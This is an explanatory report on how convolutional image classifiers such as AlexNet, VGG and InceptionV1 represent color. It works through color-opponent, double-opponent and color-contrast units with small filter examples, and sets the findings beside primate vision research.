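# Color-contrast and color-opponent units in convolutional image classifiers

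## How an image classifier receives and processes color

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and outputs a label for it, such as "lemon" or "fire truck". Since 2012, many of the best-known classifiers have been convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each contain dozens or hundreds of small pattern detectors called units. A unit's settings, called weights, come from training on labeled photographs, not from a programmer. In the first few layers, many units respond to one color and are suppressed by a roughly opposite color. These are usually called color-opponent units. Others, usually called color-contrast units, respond where two such colors meet. Physiologists had already described similar cells in the eyes and brains of monkeys, which is part of why these units attract interest.

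### From pixels to a unit's response

An image file stores each pixel as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB). *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats a picture as three stacked grids of numbers, one per color, called channels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers across its three channels.

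Most networks adjust the pixel values before processing them. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) subtract the average red, green and blue of the training photographs from every pixel, as their only preprocessing. Zero then stands for the average color of the training set, a dull tone close to mid-gray, instead of black, and channel values below the average become negative. This step sets which input counts as neutral, and whether a color "excites" or "inhibits" a unit depends on that choice.

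A first-layer unit covers a small square patch and holds one weight for every position and every channel in it. This block of weights is the unit's kernel. The unit multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up all the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

z = b + Σ w(p, c) · x(p, c), summed over all positions p in the patch and the three channels c.

The textbook's example has two channels and a patch of four positions. The first channel gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19, the second gives 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37, and their sum is 56. No later layer can recover from that sum alone how much each channel contributed.

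The network computes the sum with the same weights at every position in the image, or at every second or fourth position, depending on the step size, called the stride. Each unit therefore produces a map of responses. "Unit" here means the whole channel, not its value at one position.

The sum z is the unit's pre-activation. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative values with zero, so the output is max(0, z). *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky et al., 2012) made the ReLU a central part of its network, AlexNet. In the paper's test on a small four-layer network, ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than the older tanh function, which flattens out at both ends. The ReLU outputs zero both for a color that strongly inhibits a unit and for one that falls just short of exciting it, so the inhibition is visible only in the pre-activation.

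### Three weights make a direction in color space

A first-layer unit has three weights at each position in its patch, one each for red, green and blue. Suppose these weights are (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the bias is zero. Suppose also that the inputs are scaled so that the average color is (0, 0, 0) and strong colors lie 0.6 above or below it in each channel.

| Color of the pixel | Red, green, blue | Weighted sum | After the ReLU |
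|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Red | 0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Green | −0.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Light gray | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark gray | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Magenta | 0.6, −0.6, 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Blue | −0.6, −0.6, 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 |

A color's red, green and blue values make it a point in a three-dimensional space. The three weights form an arrow from the origin, and the weighted sum measures how far a color lies along that arrow. Here the arrow points toward yellow and away from blue, and grays score zero because the weights add up to zero. With weights of (1, 1, 1), the arrow would run along the grays, and the unit would measure only brightness. With weights of (1, 0, 0), the unit would respond to red, but just as strongly to light gray.

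The bias shifts all of these sums by the same amount. With a bias of 1.5, the example unit outputs 0.3 after the ReLU even for blue, so its output is positive for every color in the table, though its weight vector still points from blue to yellow.

A real kernel has such an arrow at every position, and the arrangement of the arrows matters as much as their direction. If every position has the same arrow, the unit responds most to a patch of uniform yellow. If the left half has (0.5, 0.5, −1) and the right half has its negative, (−0.5, −0.5, 1), the two halves' contributions cancel for uniform yellow, and the unit responds most to a patch that is yellow on the left and blue on the right.

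This arithmetic also limits what the first layer can detect. In *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Le and Kayal (2020) point out that a weighted sum of RGB values will tend to pick up an edge between particular colors, not edges in general. Swapping the colors on the two sides changes the sign of the sum. They trained a single unit to tell diagonal edges in random colors from random noise, and after 1,000 updates its accuracy was 50.2%, about chance. A small network with three first-layer units and an output unit reached 99.9%. A general edge detector therefore needs a second layer, which can add up the outputs of several first-layer units that respond to different colors. They found a similar pattern in a trained network, where the best first-layer unit separated edges from noise about 56% of the time and the best third-layer unit did so 87% to 98% of the time,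 depending on the angle. These last figures are upper bounds because they chose each unit's threshold using the test images.

Describing a unit's response to color by a single direction in RGB space is exact only for the first layer. Deeper units take their input from other units through a ReLU, so their response to color need not follow any single direction.

### Hue, chroma and lightness

RGB is convenient for screens and clumsy for describing colors, because all three numbers change when a surface merely gets brighter. A rotation of the axes fixes this. The line on which red, green and blue are equal holds all the grays, and it becomes the first new axis. Two more axes at right angles to it carry the color:

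- light–dark: (R + G + B) / √3
- red–green: (R − G) / √2
- yellow–blue: (R + G − 2B) / √6

Lightness is the position along the first axis. Perceptual scales give green more weight because the eye is more sensitive to it. Chroma is the distance from that first axis, so every gray has a chroma of zero. Hue is the angle around the axis, which gives the position on the color circle. A rotation loses no information, so the same formulas can convert a first-layer unit's weights as well as colors. The example weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) become zero on the first two axes and about 1.22 on the third, which makes this a pure yellow–blue unit.

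The angles also explain why such a unit responds to so many colors. As hue moves around the circle at fixed lightness and chroma, the weighted sum follows a cosine, which falls off slowly. Red and green each lie 60 degrees from yellow, and in the table each gets half of yellow's response. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, found similar behavior in AlexNet, whose first-layer color units were linear and broadly tuned to two directions in color space.

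The names of the axes are approximate. The ends of R − G are a pinkish red and a bluish green, and the exact opposite of pure red in RGB is cyan. Similar axes also emerge without being imposed. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) describe earlier work that applied independent component analysis, which splits signals into statistically independent parts, to natural images and produced oriented edges along dark–light, yellow–blue and red–green axes. They also give a reason not to expect an exact match with human vision. The eye compares signals from three types of cone cell, whereas a network compares the three channels of an image file, so its opposed colors should line up with the extremes of RGB.

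### AlexNet, VGG and InceptionV1

Much of the evidence on color units comes from three networks, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled web photographs. The standard version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories.

AlexNet (2012) has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from the entire previous layer. Its first layer has 96 kernels of 11 by 11 pixels at a stride of 4, so each unit has 363 weights on the image. The best-known versions of VGG (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) have 16 or 19 layers with weights, and almost all of their kernels are 3 by 3. A first-layer VGG unit has only 27 weights and very little room for a spatial pattern, so VGG needs several layers to build up a pattern as large as those AlexNet's first layer can hold.

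*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. The network has 22 layers, and its first kernels measure 7 by 7 pixels. Its first five layers hold 1,056 units in total. Researchers who study its units individually use the names in the table below for these layers.

| Layer | What it computes | Units | Receptive field, in pixels |
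|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution, stride 2 | 64 | 7×7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 64 | 11×11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 192 | 19×19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions and pooling, side by side | 256 | up to 59×59 |
| mixed3b | the same four branches, with more units | 480 | up to 91×91 |

The receptive field is the region of the image that can affect a unit's response at one position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the formula behind the last column. Starting from 1, each layer adds its kernel size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. Pooling layers count too. InceptionV1 has one after conv2d0 and another after conv2d2, and both keep only the largest value in a 3 by 3 neighborhood and move in steps of two. The first gives conv2d1 a larger receptive field than conv2d0, although conv2d1's own kernel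 spans a single position.

Conv2d1 is the only one of the five layers made up entirely of 1×1 convolutions. At each position, it computes new weighted sums of the 64 pooled values from conv2d0's units. It can therefore combine a yellow–blue unit with a blue–yellow one, but it cannot compare neighboring positions. The two mixed layers also use 1×1 convolutions, both as one of their four branches and to reduce the number of channels before the 3×3 and 5×5 kernels, which take more computation.

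### What first layers learn

Gabor filters are the other common kind of first-layer unit. Each is a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades out toward its border, so it responds to edges of one orientation and width at one place. According to *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), Gabor filters can also model simple cells, a type of neuron in the visual cortex of mammals.

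Researchers can inspect a first-layer unit by plotting its weights as a small color image. This doesn't work in deeper layers, where they often use feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it strongly excites a chosen unit. *Feature Visualization* (2017) warns that the result is usually one extreme example, which may not show the full range of images the unit responds to. The three color channels of real photographs are correlated, so the article's procedure measures that correlation in the training images and removes it before the optimization starts.

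Plots of first-layer weights look much alike across networks. In AlexNet, Krizhevsky and colleagues saw kernels tuned to various orientations and frequencies, and "various colored blobs". They had split the network across two graphics processors with few connections between the halves, and in every training run one half became largely insensitive to color while the other specialized in it. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, calls the colored kernels "color-opponent blobs".

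*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports that Gabor filters and color blobs appear on the first layer for different photographic datasets and very different training goals, including some that use no labels. They appear so reliably that researchers suspect badly chosen training settings or a bug when they don't. The paper's own experiment tested whether learned layers can be reused for another task. Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's categories at random into two halves, trained a network on one half, froze its first layers, and trained new upper layers on the other half. Accuracy barely fell when they reused only the first one or two layers, but it fell considerably when they reused the first four to seven. Early units therefore serve more than one task, but because the experiment transferred whole layers, it doesn't separate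 the contribution of the color units from that of the Gabor filters.

"Color blob" is a loose term. It can mean a unit that responds to any strong color, one that responds to yellow and is inhibited by blue, or one that responds only where yellow meets blue. This report defines these types exactly, then examines which of InceptionV1's 1,056 early units belong to each and how the deeper units arise from the shallower ones. Published counts of color-selective units disagree, so the report also considers whether the networks differ or only the measurements. It then covers which colors the units oppose, whether the photographs, the training or the network's design is responsible for the opposition, and how color and shape become harder to separate with depth. It ends with a comparison to the primate visual system, to see whether the resemblance that first drew attention to these units holds in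 detail.

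## What makes a unit color-opponent or a color-contrast detector

The term "opponent" comes from physiology. An experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as hue, and keeps the rest fixed. If some hues raise a cell's response above a baseline and others push it below, the cell is opponent along that dimension. The baseline is usually the cell's firing rate without a stimulus. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2019) applied the same definition to convolutional networks, with the response to an image of zeros as the baseline.

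A unit whose response varies with hue but stays on one side of the baseline is non-opponent. A unit that gives the same response to every hue is unresponsive. The same labels apply to patterns of light and dark. If light on the left and dark on the right excites a unit and the reverse inhibits it, the unit is spatially opponent. A unit can be opponent in hue, in space, in both or in neither.

For a first-layer unit, comparing an image x with a baseline image x₀ cancels the bias:

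z(x) − z(x₀) = Σ w · (x − x₀)

The earlier yellow–blue unit has a baseline output of 1.5, set by its bias, and outputs 0.3 for blue. Blue therefore inhibits it, even though its output never falls to zero.

### Five filters over two positions

Five small filters are enough to distinguish the types. Each covers two neighboring positions and has no bias. Channel values now run from 0 to 1, so black is (0, 0, 0), white is (1, 1, 1), blue is (0, 0, 1) and yellow is (1, 1, 0). Every filter's response to black is zero, which serves as the baseline. "Blue/yellow" means blue on the left and yellow on the right.

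| Filter | Left weights (R, G, B) | Right weights (R, G, B) | Uniform blue | Uniform yellow | White/black | Blue/yellow | Yellow/blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | −1/4, −1/4, 1/2 | −1/4, −1/4, 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| D | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
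| E | 0, 0, 1 | −1/2, −1/2, 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the numbers are pre-activations. For C and blue/yellow, the left half contributes 1 from the blue channel and the right half contributes 1/2 + 1/2 from red and green, for a total of 2.

Filter A has equal weights on the three channels, so it measures how much lighter the left half is than the right. It still gives 1/3 for yellow/blue, because yellow has two channels switched on and blue has one. Dimming the yellow to (1/2, 1/2, 0) makes its channel total equal to blue's, so A gives 0, while C still gives 1.5 for blue next to the dimmed yellow. A response to a colored edge is therefore weak evidence that a unit is specialized for color, unless the two colors are equally light.

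Filter B has the same weights on both sides. It responds to blue anywhere in its field, yellow inhibits it, and its two halves cancel at a blue–yellow edge. Filter C doesn't respond to uniform colors or light–dark edges, but it responds strongly to both blue–yellow edges, with a positive response to one and a negative response to the other. Filter D compares the blue channel on the left with the blue channel on the right and has no weight on red or green.

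Filter E responds to blue on the left without yellow on the right, including uniform blue. Its weights pair blue on the left with yellow on the right, but the weights on the right are negative, so yellow there cancels blue on the left. This pairing makes E easy to mistake for a detector of blue next to yellow, but it gives zero for both blue/yellow and yellow/blue.

### Single-opponent and double-opponent units

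B is a single-opponent unit, which means that a uniform field of its preferred color excites it. C is double-opponent, which means that it responds to patterns of color, but weakly or not at all to a uniform color. C's color opponency shows only when a color covers part of its field. When the right half is black, blue on the left gives 1 and yellow on the left gives −1. When the same color fills both halves, their contributions cancel.

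Nunez, Shapley and Gordon (2018) used this difference in *Cortical Double-Opponent Cells in Color Perception*, showing people large colored squares to stimulate single-opponent cells and fine checkerboards to stimulate mainly double-opponent ones. The filters behave the same way. On a blue and yellow checkerboard with squares the size of one position, B outputs zero and C outputs either 2 or −2.

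The two types also respond differently to a change of lighting. Patterson, Neitz and Neitz (2019), in *Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields*, explain that a single-opponent field with no spatial structure works as a simple wavelength detector and can't correct for the color of the light. A double-opponent field can, because light usually changes slowly across a scene, while surface colors change abruptly at object boundaries. If a bluish cast adds 0.2 to the blue channel everywhere, B's response rises by 0.2 and C's doesn't change. Real lighting multiplies the light from each surface instead of adding to it, so the correction is only partial. With 20% less blue in the light, C's response to uniform blue is still zero, but its response to a blue/yellow edge drops from 2 to 1.8.

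Filters can fall anywhere on a continuum between B and C. For example, adding B and C gives a filter with weights (−3/4, −3/4, 3/2) on the left and (1/4, 1/4, −1/2) on the right. Its response is 2 to blue/yellow and 1 to uniform blue. The definition sets no cutoff for a "weak" response, so a researcher who counts double-opponent units has to decide whether half the peak response qualifies.

"Double-opponent" has a second definition that can classify units differently. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, a unit counts as double-opponent if it is opponent in hue, as tested with uniform colors, and in space, as tested with gray gratings. C, the clearest double-opponent filter of the five, fails both tests because it gives zero to every stimulus. E passes both, although it responds to uniform blue and gives zero at the two blue and yellow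 edges. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, makes a related criticism, that the gratings contain no color contrast. Because the rule has no tolerance, a trained unit like C can still count as double-opponent in practice if its halves cancel imperfectly and its response crosses the baseline in both tests. The label then depends on how imperfect the cancellation is.

### Filters that split into a color and a spatial pattern

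Filters A to D have a property that E lacks. Each is the product of one spatial pattern s, with a number per position, and one color direction c, with a number per channel. Such a filter is called separable, and its response is

z = Σ s(p) · (c · x(p)), summed over positions p.

The color direction first turns the image into a single-channel picture, and the spatial pattern then acts on that picture.

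| Filter | Spatial pattern (left, right) | Color direction (R, G, B) | Responds to uniform colors? | Responds to gray patterns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | no | yes |
| B | 1, 1 | −1/4, −1/4, 1/2 | yes | no |
| C | 1, −1 | −1/2, −1/2, 1 | no | no |
| D | 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1 | no | yes |
| E | no single pattern | no single direction | yes | yes |

For a separable filter, the sums of the numbers in s and in c determine the last two columns. The filter's weighted sum is zero for every uniform color if the numbers in s add up to zero, and for every gray pattern if the numbers in c add up to zero. Filter C meets both conditions.

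Separable filters are also much easier to measure. If a stimulus consists of one pattern q in one color v, the response is (s · q) × (c · v). Apart from size and sign, the color tuning curve has the same shape for every pattern, and the spatial tuning curve has the same shape for every color. Separate experiments on color and on space are therefore enough to describe the filter completely.

E's spatial pattern depends on the color of the test stimulus. If the two positions vary only in gray level, E's halves have weights of 1 and −1, which makes it an edge filter. If they vary between yellow and blue, both halves have the same weight, which makes E a filter for uniform areas. E equals A + B + C/6, so it is mostly the sum of a light–dark edge filter and a single-opponent filter.

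Uniform blue and a white/black edge both give 1, so E's response alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Patterson and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in the most common output cells of the primate retina, which respond to both colored and achromatic edges. In one family of models that they review, later cells resolve it by adding and subtracting such signals. The same method works here with a partner filter whose weights are (1/2, 1/2, 0) on the left and (0, 0, −1) on the right. E plus the partner is a light–dark edge filter that gives zero for a blue/yellow edge, and E minus the partner is twice B.

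Real filters are rarely exactly separable, but singular value decomposition can measure how close they are. It writes a filter, laid out as a table of positions by channels, as a sum of separable filters ordered from largest to smallest. De, Horwitz and Pasternak (2022), in *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons*, used it to split each neuron's measured filter into color weights and spatial weights. The largest separable part accounted for 96.7% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) applies the method to artificial networks, arranging the weights or activations in a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position.

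E's largest separable part accounts for two-thirds of the total squared weight. It is a plain blue-channel detector, with weights (0, 0, 1) on the left and zero on the right. Keeping only this part would lose all of E's opponency, which lies in the relation between E's two halves.

### An edge filter in one channel

D is separable and measures only a step in the blue channel. It responds to blue and yellow edges with 1 and −1, as a good detector of them would, but it also gives 1 for white/black, white/yellow and blue/black. It gives zero for white/blue, an easily visible edge.

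D resembles both kinds of edge filter because it equals A plus two-thirds of C. The A part supplies the whole response to white/black. The response to blue/yellow is 1, with 4/3 from the C part and −1/3 from the A part. Le and Kayal's point that a first-layer unit tends to learn an edge mixed with particular colors applies directly to D. A first-layer unit can have any mixture of the two parts, so there is no natural gap between achromatic and double-opponent edge filters.

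Published cutoffs therefore involve a choice. Flachot classifies a first-layer kernel as a color kernel if its preferred direction is less than 45 degrees from the plane of pure color, and as a luminance kernel if the angle is larger. Flachot's axes come from the statistics of the training photographs. On the simpler light–dark, red–green and yellow–blue axes, D lies about 35 degrees from the plane, so it would count as a color kernel even though black and white excite it as strongly as blue and yellow.

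Physiologists have faced the same ambiguity. According to *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship*, one group first used "color-luminance" for cells that respond almost equally to color and luminance contrast, then renamed them "double-opponent". De and colleagues more strictly require a double-opponent cell to combine cone signals of opposite sign. By the equivalent rule for RGB channels, C is double-opponent and D isn't, because D has only one nonzero weight at each position.

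### Color-contrast and center-surround units

Researchers who use feature visualization tend to name units after the image that excites them most. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert et al., 2020) uses "color contrast" for a family of units that detect a transition from one color to a nearly complementary one, such as blue to yellow. Both C and the sum of B and C fit this description, although the sum also responds to uniform blue. The term "double-opponent" also requires that a uniform color have little effect on the unit.

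Other authors call the same filters color-opponent. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses that label for first-layer filters in the classifier ResNet-34 that are split smoothly between two near-complementary colors, which is C's layout. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses "color-opponent blobs" for AlexNet's colored first-layer kernels in general. Without a definition, a reader can't tell whether "color-opponent" refers to B or to C.

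A color center-surround unit prefers one color in the middle of its receptive field and another around it. The name describes the layout, which doesn't determine the type of opponency. If "left" and "right" in the filter table are read as "center" and "surround", C detects a blue spot on a yellow background. Blue in the center excites E and yellow in the surround inhibits it, so uniform blue excites E and a blue spot on yellow gives zero. Both units have different color weights in the center and surround, but only C detects the contrast between the two colors.

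*Normative theory of visual receptive fields* constructs the double-opponent version by computing a yellow–blue channel with weights (1/2, 1/2, −1), which are C's left-hand weights with the signs reversed, and then applying a center-surround filter to that channel. The result is separable by construction. Double-opponent fields needn't be round, though. De and Horwitz (2020), in *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1*, found that Gabor functions, which place the opposed regions side by side, described most double-opponent cells better than concentric functions did.

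Images of a unit can misleadingly suggest that it is opponent. In the 2020 paper by Harris and colleagues, one unit's gradient image, which shows how small changes at each pixel would affect its response, looked like a center-surround arrangement of red and blue or of magenta and cyan. But the unit's response stayed above baseline at every hue they tested, with a peak near pure blue. It also stayed above baseline for every gray grating, so they classified the unit as non-opponent in both hue and space.

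### When two opposite hues excite the same unit

Some studies start from the images that excite a unit most. The unit may be called opponent if these images contain two colors from opposite sides of the hue circle. Rafegas and Vanrell (2018) proposed roughly this rule for double-opponent units, and the color pairs they found were typically red and cyan, blue and yellow, or magenta and green.

Harris and colleagues objected in 2020 that opponency also depends on what inhibits a unit. A unit excited by two opposite colors might be comparing them or responding to both without distinguishing them. They also wrote that they knew of no earlier demonstration that learned convolutional units were truly opponent, with some stimuli exciting them above a baseline and others inhibiting them below it.

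Two second-layer units illustrate the objection. The first adds the outputs, after the ReLU, of B and a copy of B with all signs reversed. It gives 1 for uniform blue or uniform yellow and 0 for the three edges in the table. It detects strong color at either end of the yellow–blue axis, and no color on that axis makes its output negative. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* calls cells that respond to color without preferring a particular one "color-unsigned".

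The other unit adds the outputs of a blue detector on the left and a yellow detector on the right. If the detectors have C's left-hand and right-hand weights, the unit gives 2 for blue/yellow, as C does, so its most exciting image would look the same as C's. But it gives 1 for uniform blue or uniform yellow, and 0 for yellow/blue, where C gives −2. This unit detects a color contrast but isn't opponent. De and colleagues draw the same distinction between hypothetical cells. A cell that adds its halves linearly extracts edges, while one that partly rectifies each half before adding them responds to both edges and surfaces.

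Where the two colors appear in the image only partly determines how to classify a unit. Flachot recolored separate segments of each kernel's preferred image and found that some kernels were selective for two hues, usually about 180 degrees apart, within a single segment. That would fit the first of the two second-layer units better than C, whose preferred colors lie on different sides. A uniform color distinguishes C from the second unit, because blue on both sides excites the second unit and leaves C at zero.

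The objection is much weaker in the first layer. If colors are measured from gray, opposite colors are the vectors v and −v, and a linear unit's responses to them at the same position are w · v and −w · v. If one excites the unit, the other must inhibit it, so two opposite hues can excite a first-layer unit only at different positions, and at each of those positions the opposite of the exciting hue inhibits the unit. After the first ReLU, the opposite of an exciting color may not be inhibitory, so a count based only on exciting images becomes less reliable with depth.

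### What the ReLU hides

After the ReLU, C's outputs for the five stimuli are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 0. The strong inhibition from the yellow/blue edge is lost, so the next layer gets the same output from C for that edge as for uniform blue or a white/black edge. For the same reason, Harris and colleagues used pre-activations to find the color that inhibits each unit most.

A positive bias would preserve some of the inhibition. With a bias of 1, B's outputs would be 2, 0, 1, 1 and 1, showing both excitation and inhibition. Inhibition can lower the output only to zero, so it is not visible in a unit whose baseline output is already zero.

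The network can keep the other half of the signal by learning a second unit with the opposite weights. C's reversed partner gives 2 for yellow/blue and zero for the other four stimuli. For any pre-activation z,

z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z),

so a unit in the next layer can recover C's signed response by subtracting one output from the other. If it adds them, it gets a detector that responds to both blue/yellow and yellow/blue. Olah and colleagues report that Gabor filters in InceptionV1 and other vision models almost always come in such sign-reversed pairs. The next layer uses them to build edge detectors that respond regardless of which side is dark.

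A single first-layer unit after the ReLU is therefore only half of an opponent channel. Its weights compare two colors, but it responds only when one particular color outweighs the other. The network as a whole keeps the comparison only if another unit responds to the opposite case.

### Black or gray as the baseline

Each of the five filters has weights that add up to zero across both positions, so black and every uniform gray give the same response. The choice between them matters for these filters when a color covers only one half of the field, but otherwise seems to make little difference.

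When the right half stays at a black baseline and the color on the left varies, blue gives 1, yellow gives 0, and no color gives a negative value, so D is non-opponent. With the same weights and a mid-gray baseline of (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), blue gives 1/2 and yellow gives −1/2, so D is color-opponent.

Whether a linear unit counts as color-opponent, meaning that some hues raise its response above the baseline and others lower it, depends on whether the baseline is black or mid-gray. Suppose the stimuli are all the fully saturated hues, including pure red (1, 0, 0), pure green and pure blue. Against black, the responses to these three primaries equal the unit's three weights, and the response to every other hue is a combination of those weights with no negative coefficients. The unit is therefore opponent exactly when its weights have mixed signs. Against mid-gray, a linear unit is opponent whenever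 its response varies with hue. Each channel averages 1/2 over the full circle of saturated hues, so the unit's average response to them equals its response to gray, and any variation must put some hues above that average and others below it. Even a unit with weights (1, 0.9, 0.9), which responds mostly to brightness, counts as opponent against mid-gray.

With a gray baseline, a linear unit counts as opponent if it is sensitive to hue at all. A black baseline is stricter, but it compares every color with the darkest possible image, so it mixes the effect of hue with the effect of adding light. Physiologists often use gray; De and colleagues, for example, measured contrast from a uniform gray background. Harris and colleagues used an image of zeros and treated it as black. In a network such as VGG, where zero stands for the average color of the training photographs, an image of zeros would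 be close to the gray baseline, and more units would count as opponent.

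## The color-contrast family in InceptionV1

In their 2020 overview of early vision, Chris Olah and collaborators at OpenAI hand-sorted the 1,056 units of InceptionV1's first five layers. They divided each layer into families, which are sets of units that seem to have the same function at different orientations, sizes or hues. Color contrast is one of the two dominant families in the first layer, and other color families appear in later layers.

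To categorize a unit, the team looked at its feature visualization, photographs that activated it, the weights feeding it from the previous layer, and how the next layer used its output. The amount of evidence behind each label varies, because some units got a whole article's worth of analysis and others got a few minutes. The team used feature visualizations the way programmers use variable names, because a picture is easier to remember than a unit's number, and didn't claim that the picture captures everything the unit does.

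Automatic methods can mislabel a unit that a person would interpret correctly. Network Dissection labels a unit with the human-marked concept that best matches its responses. In mixed3b, it often weakly matched units to whole objects, which such an early layer could hardly detect. It matched one unit best with cats, but the team thought that unit detected whiskers pointing left.

### Color contrast in the first three layers

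According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter item on the overview, 85% of the units in conv2d0 (about 54 of 64) are either Gabor filters or color-contrast units. Olah's team had found that these two families dominated the first layer of every vision model it examined.

The weights of InceptionV1's color-contrast units don't split cleanly into two smooth halves, and its Gabor filters are also ragged. The team guessed that too little of the gradient reached the early layers, but said it had no way of confirming this. Training computes the gradient backward from the output and uses it to determine which way to change each weight. In a deep network, the gradient can shrink before it reaches the early layers. InceptionV1 came out before batch normalization, which rescales each unit's responses over a batch of images, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Both techniques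 made deep networks much easier to train.

A later version of the network, distributed with Google's TF-Slim library, does have batch normalization, and its first-layer weights are visibly cleaner. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used that version to illustrate the first layer in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* and credited batch normalization for the difference. The comparison fits that explanation, but it can't separate the effect of batch normalization from that of any other changes between the two networks.

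Irregularities in these units matter when counting opponent units. The two halves of an irregular unit cancel only roughly, unlike those of filter C, so the unit responds somewhat to a large patch of plain blue even though a person would still classify it as a color-contrast unit.

The color-contrast units in conv2d1 are more invariant than those in conv2d0, meaning they keep responding through more changes in the image. Because conv2d1 has 1×1 kernels, its units can gain this invariance only by pooling the outputs of several conv2d0 units that look at the same place. If two conv2d0 units both prefer blue on the left and yellow on the right, but one has its border a pixel or two further over, a conv2d1 unit with positive weights on both will respond to the edge at either offset. Complex Gabor units in the same layer pool sign-reversed Gabor filters in the same way, so they respond regardless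 of which side of an edge is dark. The team calls this pattern a union over cases.

Conv2d2 has 3×3 kernels, so it can again compare neighboring positions. Line detectors make up about a quarter of the layer, and detectors for other rudimentary shapes also appear here. Color and texture units make up another large part, including the first color center-surround units, which respond to one hue in the center and an opposing hue around it.

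Color-contrast units can be combined to build center-surround units. Olah and colleagues' equivariance article traces a circuit in which several green–purple contrast units, each with its border at a different angle, feed both a unit that prefers a green center and one that prefers a purple center. The green-centered unit responds to purple on the left and green on the right at positions left of the center, the reverse at positions right of the center, and purple above green at positions above the center. Each contrast unit therefore has a positive weight where its green side faces inward and a negative weight on the opposite side of the center. From one contrast unit to the next, the pattern of weights rotates by the same angle as the border. The purple-centered unit has the same weights with the positive and negative regions swapped.

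The resulting center-surround unit has no preferred orientation, although all its inputs do. If the contrast units don't respond to a uniform color, a center-surround unit that takes input only from them won't either, so it will be double-opponent in the strict sense, like filter C and unlike filter E.

### A detector for the absence of color

Before mixed3a, the color-contrast units compare a hue with a nearly complementary one, such as blue with yellow. From mixed3a on, many color units instead compare a color with the absence of color. That layer also has a family of units for black and white.

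Almost all of the black-and-white detector's large weights are negative, and they come from conv2d2 units that respond to colors. The team summarizes the computation as roughly NOT (color 1 OR color 2 OR ...).

A small example shows why that works. It uses the colors from the first section, measured from average gray, with strong colors 0.6 above or below it in each channel. A yellow–blue unit has weights (0.5, 0.5, −1), and a red–green unit has weights (1, −1, 0). Adding a sign-reversed copy of each and applying a ReLU to all of them gives four color units, one each for yellow, blue, red and green. A detector has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 on each of these units.

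| Color | Yellow unit | Blue unit | Red unit | Green unit | Detector's sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any gray | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Red | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Green | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Pale yellow | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Any strong color silences the detector. One active color unit is enough to do this, which corresponds to the OR in the logical formula, and the negative weights correspond to the NOT. The color units' outputs are never below zero, so negative weights can only lower the sum, and the detector's activity on a gray image must come from its bias or its few positive weights. The formula is only approximate, because a weak color such as pale yellow reduces the detector's activity without silencing it.

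Without the blue unit, the detector outputs 1 for blue, as it does for gray. It needs units covering the whole color circle to distinguish every color from gray.

A black-and-white detector can't appear in the first layer, because any color that inhibits a first-layer unit has an opposite that excites it. A ReLU must first split the yellow–blue axis into two units, each inactive for the other's color, before a later unit can put a negative weight on both. These sign-reversed pairs preserve an opponent signal through the ReLU, and they also let the network measure distance from gray in any direction.

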